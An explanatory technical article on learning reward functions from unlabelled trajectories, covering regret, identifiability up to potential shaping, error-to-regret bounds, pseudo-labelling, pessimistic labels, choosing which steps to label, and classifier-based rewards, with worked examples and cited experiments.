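# Loss functions for learning rewards from unlabelled trajectories

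## What unlabelled trajectories can reveal about a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting reward, a number it receives after each step. A reward function produces these numbers, but for many tasks, such as driving considerately, nobody can write one down accurately. Reward learning algorithms try to infer the function from data. They use a loss function to measure how badly a candidate reward fits the data, and adjust the candidate until the loss is small.

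The easiest data to collect are trajectories, which record the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. Robots, vehicles and simulators produce them in large quantities, and a single collection can mix runs by scripted, random and trained controllers with runs by people, as in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020). Trajectories are unlabelled when nobody has recorded how much reward each step earned, which is usually the case.

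Someone who watches a driver for an hour can form opinions about what she wants, but only by assuming that she is trying to get somewhere and is fairly good at it. Without some assumption of that kind, a log of behaviour fits every reward function, so every loss function for learning rewards from unlabelled trajectories has to bring in an assumption from outside the log.

### Return, policy value, occupancy and regret

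Researchers usually model a sequential task as a Markov decision process. In a state s the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The transition function τ gives these probabilities, and the initial distribution μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1.

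A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory ξ is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The policy value J(π) is the average return of the trajectories that π produces. An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

There is a second way to compute J, and most of the theory of reward learning leans on it. The occupancy measure of a policy counts how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

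d_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Prob(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

Write R(s, a) for the average of R(s, a, s′) over the next states that τ allows. Then

J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) · R(s, a), with the sum over all state-action pairs.

This is a dot product of two lists of numbers, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses it to split policy evaluation into two steps. The occupancy depends on the environment and the policy but not the reward, and the reward list is the same for every policy.

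From here on R is the true reward, the one that captures what people want, and R̂ is a candidate that some method has proposed. Suppose π̂ is optimal under R̂. The regret of R̂ is the true value that an agent loses by following π̂ in place of a truly optimal policy π*:

regret(R̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂), with both values under the true reward R.

When several policies tie for the best under R̂, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) bases the loss on the worst of them. This is the cautious choice, because R̂ gives no basis for choosing among them.

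### A problem with two paths

In a small example, an agent starts in state A, moves to B or C, and then moves to an end state, where it earns nothing more. The true reward is 0 for both first moves, 2 for leaving B and 1 for leaving C. With a discount of 0.5, the path through B has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the path through C has a return of 0.5.

A policy in this problem is defined by the probability p of going from A to B. Its occupancy is p on the move from A to B, 1 − p on the move from A to C, p/2 on leaving B and (1 − p)/2 on leaving C. The dot product of this occupancy with the true reward is J = 0.5 + 0.5p, so the best policy always goes through B and the worst always goes through C.

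Now take two candidate rewards. The "shaped" candidate looks nothing like the truth. The "reversed" candidate looks quite close to it.

| | True reward | Shaped candidate | Reversed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaving B | 2 | −2 | 1.45 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving C | 1 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Return through B | 1 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Return through C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Path of an agent that maximises it | B | B | C |
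| Regret | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises the shaped candidate behaves optimally, while one that maximises the reversed candidate goes through C and loses 0.5, the largest possible loss in this problem. Yet the Euclidean distance from the true reward (the square root of the summed squared differences) is about 4.5 for the shaped candidate and about 0.8 for the reversed one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this mismatch is general. Multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference between policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

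### Behaviour alone fits every reward

Suppose a log holds ten thousand runs of the two-path problem from an unknown source, and all of them go through B. An agent that maximises the true reward would produce this log. So would an agent that *minimises* the reversed candidate, since 0.725 is less than 0.775, or a script that always turns towards B. If the script produced the runs, any reward is consistent with the log.

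Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so a planner represents all of an agent's competence, biases and confusions. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. The result holds even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more trajectories don't help. The likelihood of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners, which is undefined without a probability for each planner.

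Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot rule out the script by preferring simple explanations. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three degenerate explanations are barely longer than that: a script with a reward of zero everywhere; a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did; and a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent did. Negating both the planner and the reward of any sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour. The argument depends on the programming language, and they concede that a contrived language can break it. But choosing the language to favour the explanation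 one already believes is itself an assumption about the agent.

Suppose the return through B minus the return through C could be anything from −M to M. A policy that goes through B with probability p then has a regret of up to (1 − p)M if B is the better path and up to pM if C is. Choosing between the paths with a fair coin minimizes the worst-case regret, at M/2. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that, whatever policy the observer follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have.

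To learn about a reward from a log of trajectories, we need an assumption that relates the log to the reward. Lazzati and Metelli define feedback as a pair consisting of data and such an assumption. The same data can support different conclusions under different assumptions.

### Three places to get the missing information

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, which are trajectories from an agent that the learner assumes to act well, or nearly well, under the true reward. Skalse and Abate list the three usual models of this agent. Under the optimality model, it follows an optimal policy. Under Boltzmann rationality, it takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β makes the agent more likely to choose the best actions. Under maximum causal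 entropy, it maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness in its choices.

Under these models, a learner can infer very different amounts about the reward from the same log. If an optimal demonstrator always goes through B, the learner can conclude only that D, the return gap between the paths, is not negative. A constant reward satisfies this condition. The same thing happens in large problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a constant reward always fits the demonstrations and that a solver may well return it unless there are further constraints or a rule for choosing among the compatible rewards. By contrast, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 goes through B about 62% of the time, because her odds of choosing B over C are exp(0.5) to 1. The learner can take the logarithm of the odds to get D = 0.5. Her mistakes carry information because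 their frequency depends on how much return they lose.

The learner has to know β to recover D exactly from the odds. If it knows only that β is positive, the odds determine D up to a positive multiple. If β might be negative, even the sign of D is lost, which is the ambiguity between a reward and its negation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies identifiability, meaning how far each kind of data determines the reward given unlimited samples. An optimal policy that gives every optimal action some probability is consistent with a wide family of rewards, because one can choose a new value for every state and then lower the reward of each non-optimal action by any amount. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies determine the reward up to two harmless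 changes, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which the next part explains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no quantity of data from an entropy-regularised expert removes the shaping ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite to general state and action spaces, where the reward is also undetermined on events that have probability zero under the expert's behaviour.

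In practice, the learner often knows the source of only a small part of the data. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) starts from expert demonstrations and unlabelled robot runs. Its simplest method gives a reward of 1 to every state in the demonstrations and 0 to every state in the unlabelled runs, which wrongly penalises any good behaviour in those runs.

A person can label or compare a few parts of the log. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* uses either a set of successful episodes or per-step rewards on a subset of trajectories. It fits a reward model to this supervision, then uses the model to annotate the remaining data. A per-step label determines the reward only at that step, so the rewards at unlabelled steps depend on how the model generalises.

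Labels on whole trajectories are less informative. An annotator who reported the exact return of every path in the two-path problem would report 1 and 0.5, and the shaped candidate gives the same returns. Comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better, narrow down the reward slightly less than these labels do. The standard model of comparisons assumes Boltzmann noise, so the person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)). With β = 1, she prefers the path through B 62% of the time. The Boltzmann demonstrator takes that path equally often, because both probabilities depend only on the 0.5 difference in return.

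Noiseless comparisons reveal less about a reward than noisy ones, because they show only the order of the returns and not their size. Order is enough when every action has a certain outcome, but it may not be when outcomes are random. For example, returns of 0, 0.4 and 1 have the same order as returns of 0, 0.9 and 1, but a coin toss between the worst and the best is worth 0.5, which is better than the middle option in the first case and worse in the second. Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons as possibly insufficient even for finding an optimal policy. They also warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

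*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons and less deliberate signals, such as pushing a robot away or switching it off, as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, with the reward in mind. This one assumption covers many kinds of data, but it is only as good as the model of how people choose.

Unlabelled trajectories show directly how the environment responds to actions. With enough of them, one can estimate the transition function τ and use it to compute the occupancy measure d_π of any policy π. Computing the policy's return, J = Σ d_π R, also requires the reward R, which is still unknown.

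*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how much an agent can learn before it has a reward. The agent first explores an environment without a reward, then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed. With n states, m actions and episodes of H steps, on the order of H⁵n²m/ε² episodes (ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms) are enough to compute a policy within ε of the best for any number of rewards, with no further data. The paper also proves that any method needs at least about H²n²m/ε² episodes. Not knowing the reward in advance therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly n.

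Jin and colleagues' guarantee depends on coverage, the extent to which the data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Their algorithm explores deliberately, so that every state some policy can reach with more than a small probability appears in the data, with each of its actions, at least 1/(2nmH) times as often as under the policy most likely to reach it. An existing log may lack this coverage. For example, ten thousand runs through B provide no evidence about what happens after C. Even with good coverage, the reward in their setting is still supplied separately from the data.

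### Three changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Most data leave some ambiguity about the reward, but not all of it matters. If two rewards rank all policies in the same order, an agent loses nothing by maximising one instead of the other. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve this order.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. It multiplies every J by that constant too.

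*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, picks a number Φ(s) for every state, the potential, and changes the reward to

R̂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), so γΦ(s₁) cancels, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and every policy's value shifts by the average of −Φ(s₀) over starting states. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When episodes end after finitely many steps, the potential of the end state must be zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) specifies. Otherwise a term remains whose size depends on the episode's length.

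The shaped candidate comes from the true reward in this way, with Φ(B) = 4 and a potential of zero everywhere else. The move from A to B gains 0.5 × 4 = 2, and leaving B loses 4. Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the returns of all trajectories from a given state differ by the same constant under two rewards, then the rewards differ by potential shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a related test. Adding a term F preserves the order of policies for every original reward exactly when every policy is optimal under F alone. Here F is 2 for the move to B, −4 for leaving B and 0 elsewhere, so both paths have a return of 0 under F.

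*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, if leaving B led to either of two end states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for both would be interchangeable with a reward of 4 for one and 0 for the other. S′-redistribution can also assign any reward to impossible transitions. In the original two-path problem, every move has only one possible outcome, so S′-redistribution can only change the rewards of impossible transitions, such as a jump from A straight to the end.

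Skalse and Abate proved that the list is complete. In a fixed environment where every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can turn the first into the second by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, in any order.

The "if" half follows from how the changes affect J. The "only if" half uses the dot product. The occupancy measures of all policies fill out a solid region with n(m − 1) dimensions, for n states and m actions. Each reward defines a linear function on that region, and two linear functions that order the points of a solid region alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so J₁ = aJ₂ + b with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and shaping with a potential of −b on the starting states accounts for b. After these changes, the two rewards have equal J for every policy, so their difference, averaged over next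 states, has a zero dot product with every occupancy measure. Such differences form a space of n − 1 dimensions. Shaping with an average starting potential of zero produces a subspace of the same dimension, so the two spaces are equal. The only other freedom is to redistribute reward among next states without changing its average.

The two-path problem illustrates the theorem. Any reward there is a list of four numbers. If Φ(B) is the reward for leaving B, Φ(C) is the reward for leaving C, and Φ(A) is the return through C, then after shaping, the move from A to B earns D, the return through B minus the return through C, and the other three moves earn 0. D is 0.5 for both the true reward and the shaped candidate, and −0.05 for the reversed candidate. Scaling can change the size of D but not its sign, so the problem has only three essentially different rewards, one that favours B, one that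 favours C, and one that is indifferent. The reversed candidate's D is close to 0, but its regret is the maximum because regret jumps where D changes sign, and a smooth loss will not reproduce that jump.

Together with the results on ambiguity, the theorem shows which data suffice to recover the order of policies. Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. A learner with the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited data therefore recovers the true order of all policies, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) observes. Optimal demonstrations are not enough in general, because a finite problem has only finitely many sets of optimal actions but infinitely many ways to order its policies.

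The theorem assumes a fixed environment and a fixed discount. Someone who trains an agent on the shaped candidate with a discount of 0.9 gets 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 for the path through B and 0.9 for the path through C. The agent goes through C, although the path through B has the higher true return at that discount, 1.8 against 0.9. Shaping is harmless only at the discount used to construct it. This matters in practice because people often pick the discount by habit. Skalse and Abate found that none of the three standard demonstrator models is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong transition function. Except in trivial environments, the learner can end up with a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward.

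Rewards that differ only by redistribution can stop being interchangeable when the dynamics change. If leaving B always led to the end state worth 4 in the example above, the two rewards for leaving B that were interchangeable there would be worth 4 and 2. Skalse and colleagues show that when the data cannot detect redistribution and a state-action pair's transition probabilities differ between training and use, the learned reward may assign that pair any expected value in the new environment. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. Rewards that depend only on the state and action cannot be redistributed over outcomes, but shaping is then awkward to express because it refers to the next state.

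### Losses from data and losses that need the truth

A user of a learned reward cares about regret, but nobody can compute it from unlabelled data because the formula contains the true reward, R. Nor can anyone compute a distance between R̂ and R from such data, even one that ignores shaping and scale and so would put the shaped candidate at zero. Researchers can evaluate these quantities in a proof, where R is a symbol, or in a test where they write R themselves, hide it from the learner and compare R̂ with R afterwards, as the two-path problem allows.

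A training loss has to be computed from what the learner has, which may be labels on some steps, a record of which trajectories an expert produced, comparisons, or estimated transitions. A low loss is evidence of a good reward only if an argument connects the loss to regret. Suppose the annotators in the two-path problem had labelled only the first moves. Both labels would be 0. The reversed candidate would fit them exactly despite having the largest possible regret, while the shaped candidate, which has no regret, would miss one of them by 2. A larger test set drawn from the same kind of step would not expose the error. The general reason, given by Skalse and colleagues in *STARC*, is that a test set checks the reward only on the distribution it came from, and an agent that maximises the reward moves to a different one.

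A direct way to evaluate a learned reward R̂ is to train an agent on it and score the agent under the true reward R. This requires access to R and takes a lot of computation, and when the score is poor, it is difficult to tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent's training failed.

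## Step-by-step reward error, with a few labels and many unlabelled trajectories

A learner that has reward labels for some steps can check a candidate reward against them one transition at a time. The usual loss is the average squared error:

L₂(R̂) = average of (R̂(s, a, s′) − R(s, a, s′))² over the labelled transitions.

Noise in the labels adds its own variance to this loss, but the addition is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate stays the same. A stricter measure is the largest error:

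L∞(R̂) = maximum of |R̂(s, a, s′) − R(s, a, s′)| over all transitions.

The learner cannot compute the largest error, because the maximum includes unlabelled transitions. It is still the better place to start, because it leads to a bound on regret in two short steps.

### From one-step error to regret

Suppose the largest error is ε, and write Ĵ(π) for the value of a policy under the candidate reward. Run one policy π and score it under both rewards. The trajectories are the same in both cases, and at step t the two rewards differ by at most ε, which the discount reduces to γᵗε. Therefore

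|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Now let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the candidate. Adding and subtracting their candidate values gives

regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The outer brackets each compare one policy's value under two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. Hence

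regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

If training stops early and the agent's value under R̂ is η below the best possible, the middle bracket can be as large as η, which adds η to the bound.

Without further assumptions, this bound is tight. For example, an agent might choose once between two states and stay there forever, earning 0.6 per step in one and 0.5 in the other. A candidate reward function that assigns 0.55 to both has a maximum error of ε = 0.05. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing the worse state, it loses 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

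Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, apply the same three-bracket argument to an agent whose model of the environment has errors in both the rewards and the transition probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical result adds a term γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²) to the one-policy bound, where ε_T is the summed absolute error in the next-state probabilities. With a discount of 0.99, a policy can be worth at most 100. A reward error of 0.01 then changes its estimated value by at most 1, while a transition error of 0.01 can change it by up to 49.5 under the classical formula and about 33 under Lobel and Parr's exact one. The transition error has a larger effect because a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the episode, while a wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs. Unlabelled trajectories are therefore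 useful even though they contain no rewards, because they reduce the transition error.

### The two candidates under these losses

In the two-path problem the discount is 0.5, so the regret bound is 4ε.

| | Shaped candidate | Reversed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 4 | 0.55 |
| Average squared error over the four moves | 5 | 0.15 |
| Bound on regret | 16 | 2.2 |
| Actual regret | 0 | 0.5 |

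Both losses rank the candidates the wrong way round. Neither bound is informative, since no policy in this problem can lose more than 0.5.

The bound for the reversed candidate is loose because it allows for an error of 0.55 at every step forever. The errors occur only on the second move, where the discount halves them. The three brackets are 0.275, −0.05 and 0.275, which sum to the true regret of 0.5.

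The bound is useful when ε is small. If ε is below 0.125, the bound guarantees a regret of less than 0.5. An agent that picks a path has a regret of either 0 or 0.5, so its regret must then be 0. A direct calculation shows that this also holds for slightly larger errors, up to 1/6 on every move.

The shaped candidate scores badly because these losses count potential shaping as an error. This is harmless if the learner can represent R exactly and has labels for every move, because R then has a loss of zero. It matters when the learner has to choose among imperfect candidates, and here it would choose the reversed one over the shaped one.

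### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound depends on the largest error, but the learner minimises the average error over its labelled data. Suppose annotators label 1,000 runs of the two-path problem, of which 990 go through B and 10 through C. A candidate reward is correct except that it gives 3 for leaving C, where the true reward is 1. It is wrong on only 10 of the 2,000 labels, so its average squared error is 0.02, much smaller than the reversed candidate's. But under this candidate the return is 1.5 through C and 1 through B, so the agent goes through C and loses 0.5 in true return.

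This is an instance of distribution shift, because the learned policy visits different transitions from the ones in the data. It is worse than a random shift because the agent seeks high predicted rewards. Where data are thin, a fitted reward model overestimates some rewards and underestimates others, and the agent favours the transitions whose rewards are overestimated.

The size of the problem depends on a ratio. Scale a policy's occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that it sums to one, and let C be the largest factor by which the policy visits any transition more often than the data do. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, call C the concentrability coefficient. The average squared error under the policy is at most C times the average on the data. They use this to control Bellman errors, but the argument works for any function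 of the transition, so for reward errors it gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √C · √L₂ / (1 − γ).

In the example, the move from state A to state C makes up half of the discounted visits of a policy that always goes through state C, but only 0.5% of the data. The ratio C is therefore 100, which makes the bound on the value error ten times larger than it would be with a ratio of 1. The bound is 2.8, and the actual error is 1. If no run had gone through state C, the ratio would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

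A regret bound needs a finite ratio for both π* and π̂, but π̂ is unknown until the reward has been learned. The simplest solution is to require full coverage, meaning a finite ratio for every policy, though few logs have it.

Jiang and Xie describe a weaker requirement for linear models. If the error is a weighted sum of known features, the data only need to vary in the feature directions that the policy uses, even if C is infinite. Labels on many roads through B could then determine the reward for an unseen road through C, provided that the reward depends only on, say, width and traffic. The guarantee fails if this assumption about the features is wrong.

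Coverage of single steps is much easier to get than coverage of whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, logged by an agent that chooses at random. A policy that always takes the same action takes it only twice as often as the logging agent does, but its 20-step trajectory appears in about one in a million logged runs.

### Filling in the missing rewards

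In practice, few steps are labelled. A common method, pseudo-labelling, fits a reward model to the labelled steps, uses it to predict rewards for the unlabelled ones, and trains a policy on all the data with offline reinforcement learning, which involves no new interaction with the environment.

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* is an early test of this approach, on four manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm with camera input. Each task had about 8,000 episodes. Half were available for reward learning, and between 16 and 47 had a label on every step. The reward was 1 when the arm had solved the task and 0 otherwise, so the loss was cross-entropy, the usual substitute for squared error when labels are binary.

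A reward model trained on the labelled episodes alone gave erratic results, and on some tasks its policy did no better than one that simply copied the demonstrators' actions. Adding the unlabelled steps to the loss with a provisional label of 0 produced policies that came close to those trained on true rewards. This method is related to the classifiers that separate expert from unlabelled behaviour. Using eight times as many labels helped the labelled-only model but made little difference to the model that also used unlabelled steps.

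The policy-learning algorithm mattered as much as the reward model. An algorithm that imitates the better logged actions worked with the learned rewards, but D4PG, which isn't constrained to stay near the logged actions, failed to learn any useful policy from them. One possible reason, based on the coverage argument, is that a policy that stays near the data keeps C small. Classification scores of the reward models correlated with the return of the final policies, but too weakly to pick the best model in advance.

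Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a cruder method, giving every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, set to zero. They tested it with 10,000 labelled expert transitions and a much larger unlabelled set, on a one-legged hopping robot and a four-legged robot that has to cross a maze. Scores near 100 indicate expert performance.

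| Task and unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Predicted rewards | Zero rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre behaviour | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |

Zero rewards beat predicted rewards every time. Yu and colleagues explain that the policy learns to favour steps whose predicted rewards are too high, whereas a zero label can only be too low, so it never steers the policy towards a bad step.

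Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero does no harm if annotators label the same fraction f of the data at every state and action. The average recorded reward is then f·R(s, a), and this positive scaling of the true reward preserves the ranking of policies. Uneven labelling can change the ranking. Suppose annotators in the two-path problem label half of the exits from C but only a tenth of the exits from B. The average recorded rewards are then 0.5 for leaving C and 0.2 for leaving B, so the agent takes the wrong path.

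The experiments include failures of this kind. With 10,000 labelled transitions of mediocre quality and a million random unlabelled ones, the hopper scored 9.9 when the unlabelled transitions were given zero reward and 28.7 when only the labelled data was used. Keeping only the unlabelled transitions with high estimated value raised the score to 33.2.

### Labels that are deliberately too low

A third option is to predict each reward and then subtract a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction, so that the label probably falls below the truth. The three-bracket proof explains why this helps. If R̂ is nowhere above R, then Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) cannot be positive, and only one bracket can still contribute:

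regret ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

The learned policy no longer appears in the bound, so the labels only need to cover the steps that the best policy would take. In the example with 990 runs through B, a large enough margin on the ten exits from C would keep the agent on B. Pessimism doesn't help in this way when the best path has little data. If 990 runs had gone through C instead, the margin would fall on B and could keep the agent away from it.

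Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this approach for linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. They fit the reward by squared error with a small penalty on large weights, subtract the margin, and replace negative results with zero. Where labels are very scarce, every pseudo-label becomes zero and the method reduces to the one that Yu and colleagues tested. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with rewards of at most 1, their bound is

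regret ≲ √(d³ / (N₀c₀ + N₁c₁)) / (1 − γ)² + √(d² / (N₀c₀)) / (1 − γ).

Here N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and c₀ and c₁ measure how well each set covers the best policy, with larger values meaning better coverage. More unlabelled data shrink only the part that contains N₁. With unlimited unlabelled data, only the reward remains unknown, and Hu and colleagues note that the sequential problem then becomes a linear bandit, a one-shot choice with an unknown linear payoff.

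Their method also subtracts a margin from the estimated state-action values, to allow for uncertainty about transitions. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, drop that margin and are pessimistic about rewards only. They replace full coverage of the labelled data with a condition they call semi-coverage: the labelled data must cover the best policy, and the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover every policy. For a learner that estimates the transition probabilities, they prove

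regret ≤ 2αR_max/(1 − γ)² + (c/(1 − γ)²) · [√B_L · e_R + γ V_max √B_D · e_P].

- α is the probability that a pseudo-label exceeds the true reward, and the learner can set it close to zero.
- e_R is the root of the average squared reward error on the labelled data, and B_L is the coverage ratio of the best policy there.
- e_P is the average error in the estimated transition probabilities, and B_D is the worst coverage ratio of any policy on all the data together.
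- R_max is the largest reward, V_max is R_max/(1 − γ), and c is a constant.

In a finite problem, e_P shrinks as one over the square root of the total number of transitions, labelled or not. So if B_D is finite, the transition part of the bound goes to zero as unlabelled data accumulate.

The reward error e_R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, for the same reason that the standard error of an average of n noisy measurements does. Halving e_R takes four times as many labels, however much unlabelled data there is.

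Unlabelled data can still narrow the margin somewhat. Zhu and colleagues fit a flexible model, a random forest, to the labels. They then fit one simple linear model to the forest's mistakes on the labelled steps and another to its predictions on the unlabelled steps, and add the two. The uncertainty in the part fitted to predictions disappears as the unlabelled set grows. The remaining uncertainty depends on the forest's mistakes, which are small if the forest is good. This method reduces the constant in front of 1/√n but doesn't change the rate.

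Their application is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. An implanted device records neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every two minutes. They built a simulator from one patient's recordings, used it to generate 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations, and repeated the experiment 200 times. Rewards are negative, so a total closer to zero is better.

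| Method | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Semi-pessimistic labels | −1124 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | −1142 |
| Plain predicted rewards | −1166 |
| Labelled data only, pessimistic | −1179 |
| Labelled data only | −1198 |
| Lowest-reward labels | −1205 |

The standard errors are at most 2.3, so the order of the methods is unlikely to be due to chance. But the best and worst methods are only about 7% apart, and the comparison used a simulator of a single patient. Giving unlabelled steps the lowest reward did worse than discarding them. This method's labels have a constant bias, and in a separate synthetic test its regret grew as unlabelled data were added.

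Zhu and colleagues think their method outperformed Hu and colleagues' because the unlabelled data came from random stimulation, which covered the problem well enough that no margin for transitions was needed. In a further simulation, adding such a margin helped when the unlabelled data came from a policy close to the best one and covered little else.

### Choosing which steps to label

If labels limit the result, it matters where they go. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start from a log with no rewards and a budget of labels to spend one at a time. For linear problems, they bound the regret after b labels by a quantity that depends only on the fixed log, plus

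(2α_b/(1 − γ)) · √(average of σ_b(s, a)² over the steps of the best policy).

Here σ_b is the remaining uncertainty about a step's reward, and α_b sets the width of the confidence interval. Labels can change only this added term, so the ideal step to label is one that the best policy visits and whose reward is uncertain.

The route is unknown, so their method, SURE, estimates it. After each label it refits a pessimistic reward and a policy, picks out the logged transitions with the highest estimated value, and works out which unlabelled steps tend to lead to them under the current policy. Each step then gets the score

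ρ_b · σ_b² / (1 + σ_b²),

where ρ_b is high for steps that lead towards those valuable transitions. Part of ρ_b simply follows the frequencies in the log, as a safeguard for rounds in which the value estimates are poor.

In small problems that satisfied the linear assumptions exactly, with 48 states and 4,096 logged transitions, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return available with every reward labelled. Labelling steps chosen at random required 132. The reward had only eight unknown weights, one for each known feature, so 12 well-placed labels nearly determine them.

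The theory no longer applies exactly on four continuous control tasks with learned features. SURE reached the 95% level after labelling 0.15% to 0.71% of the states in two mazes and a running task, while random choice needed 2.25% to 7.06%. In a smaller two-room task, SURE needed 3.17%. Because the logs differ in size, a lower percentage can mean more labels. In the large maze, 0.15% of the four million transitions is about 6,000 labels, while 3.17% of the two-room log is fewer than 500. Scoring by uncertainty alone needed about 19 times as many labels as SURE in the large maze, because many uncertain places there are far from any good route. Scoring by ρ_b alone needed about six times as many as SURE in the running task.

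## Telling expert behaviour from unlabelled behaviour

Even when nobody can label rewards, someone may be able to demonstrate the task a few times. The learner has a small set of demonstrations and a large, fixed set of unlabelled trajectories, which can contain failures, attempts at other tasks and some successes. It can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use the classifier's score as a reward, so that an agent gets a higher reward in states that look like the demonstrations.

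Offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), the method in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trains such a classifier, scores every state in both sets with it, and then runs offline reinforcement learning on the scored data. The classifier D gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the cross-entropy

L(D) = average of −log D(s) over demonstration states + average of −log(1 − D(s)) over unlabelled states.

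### The score is a ratio of visit frequencies

Let p_E(s) be the fraction of demonstration states that equal s, and p_U(s) the same fraction for the unlabelled set. The part of the loss that involves s is

−p_E(s) log D(s) − p_U(s) log(1 − D(s)).

Its derivative is zero when p_E/D = p_U/(1 − D), so the best score is

D*(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_U(s)) = r/(1 + r), where r = p_E(s)/p_U(s).

The score depends only on r, the ratio of how often the expert visits the state to how often the unlabelled runs do, and does not use the true reward.

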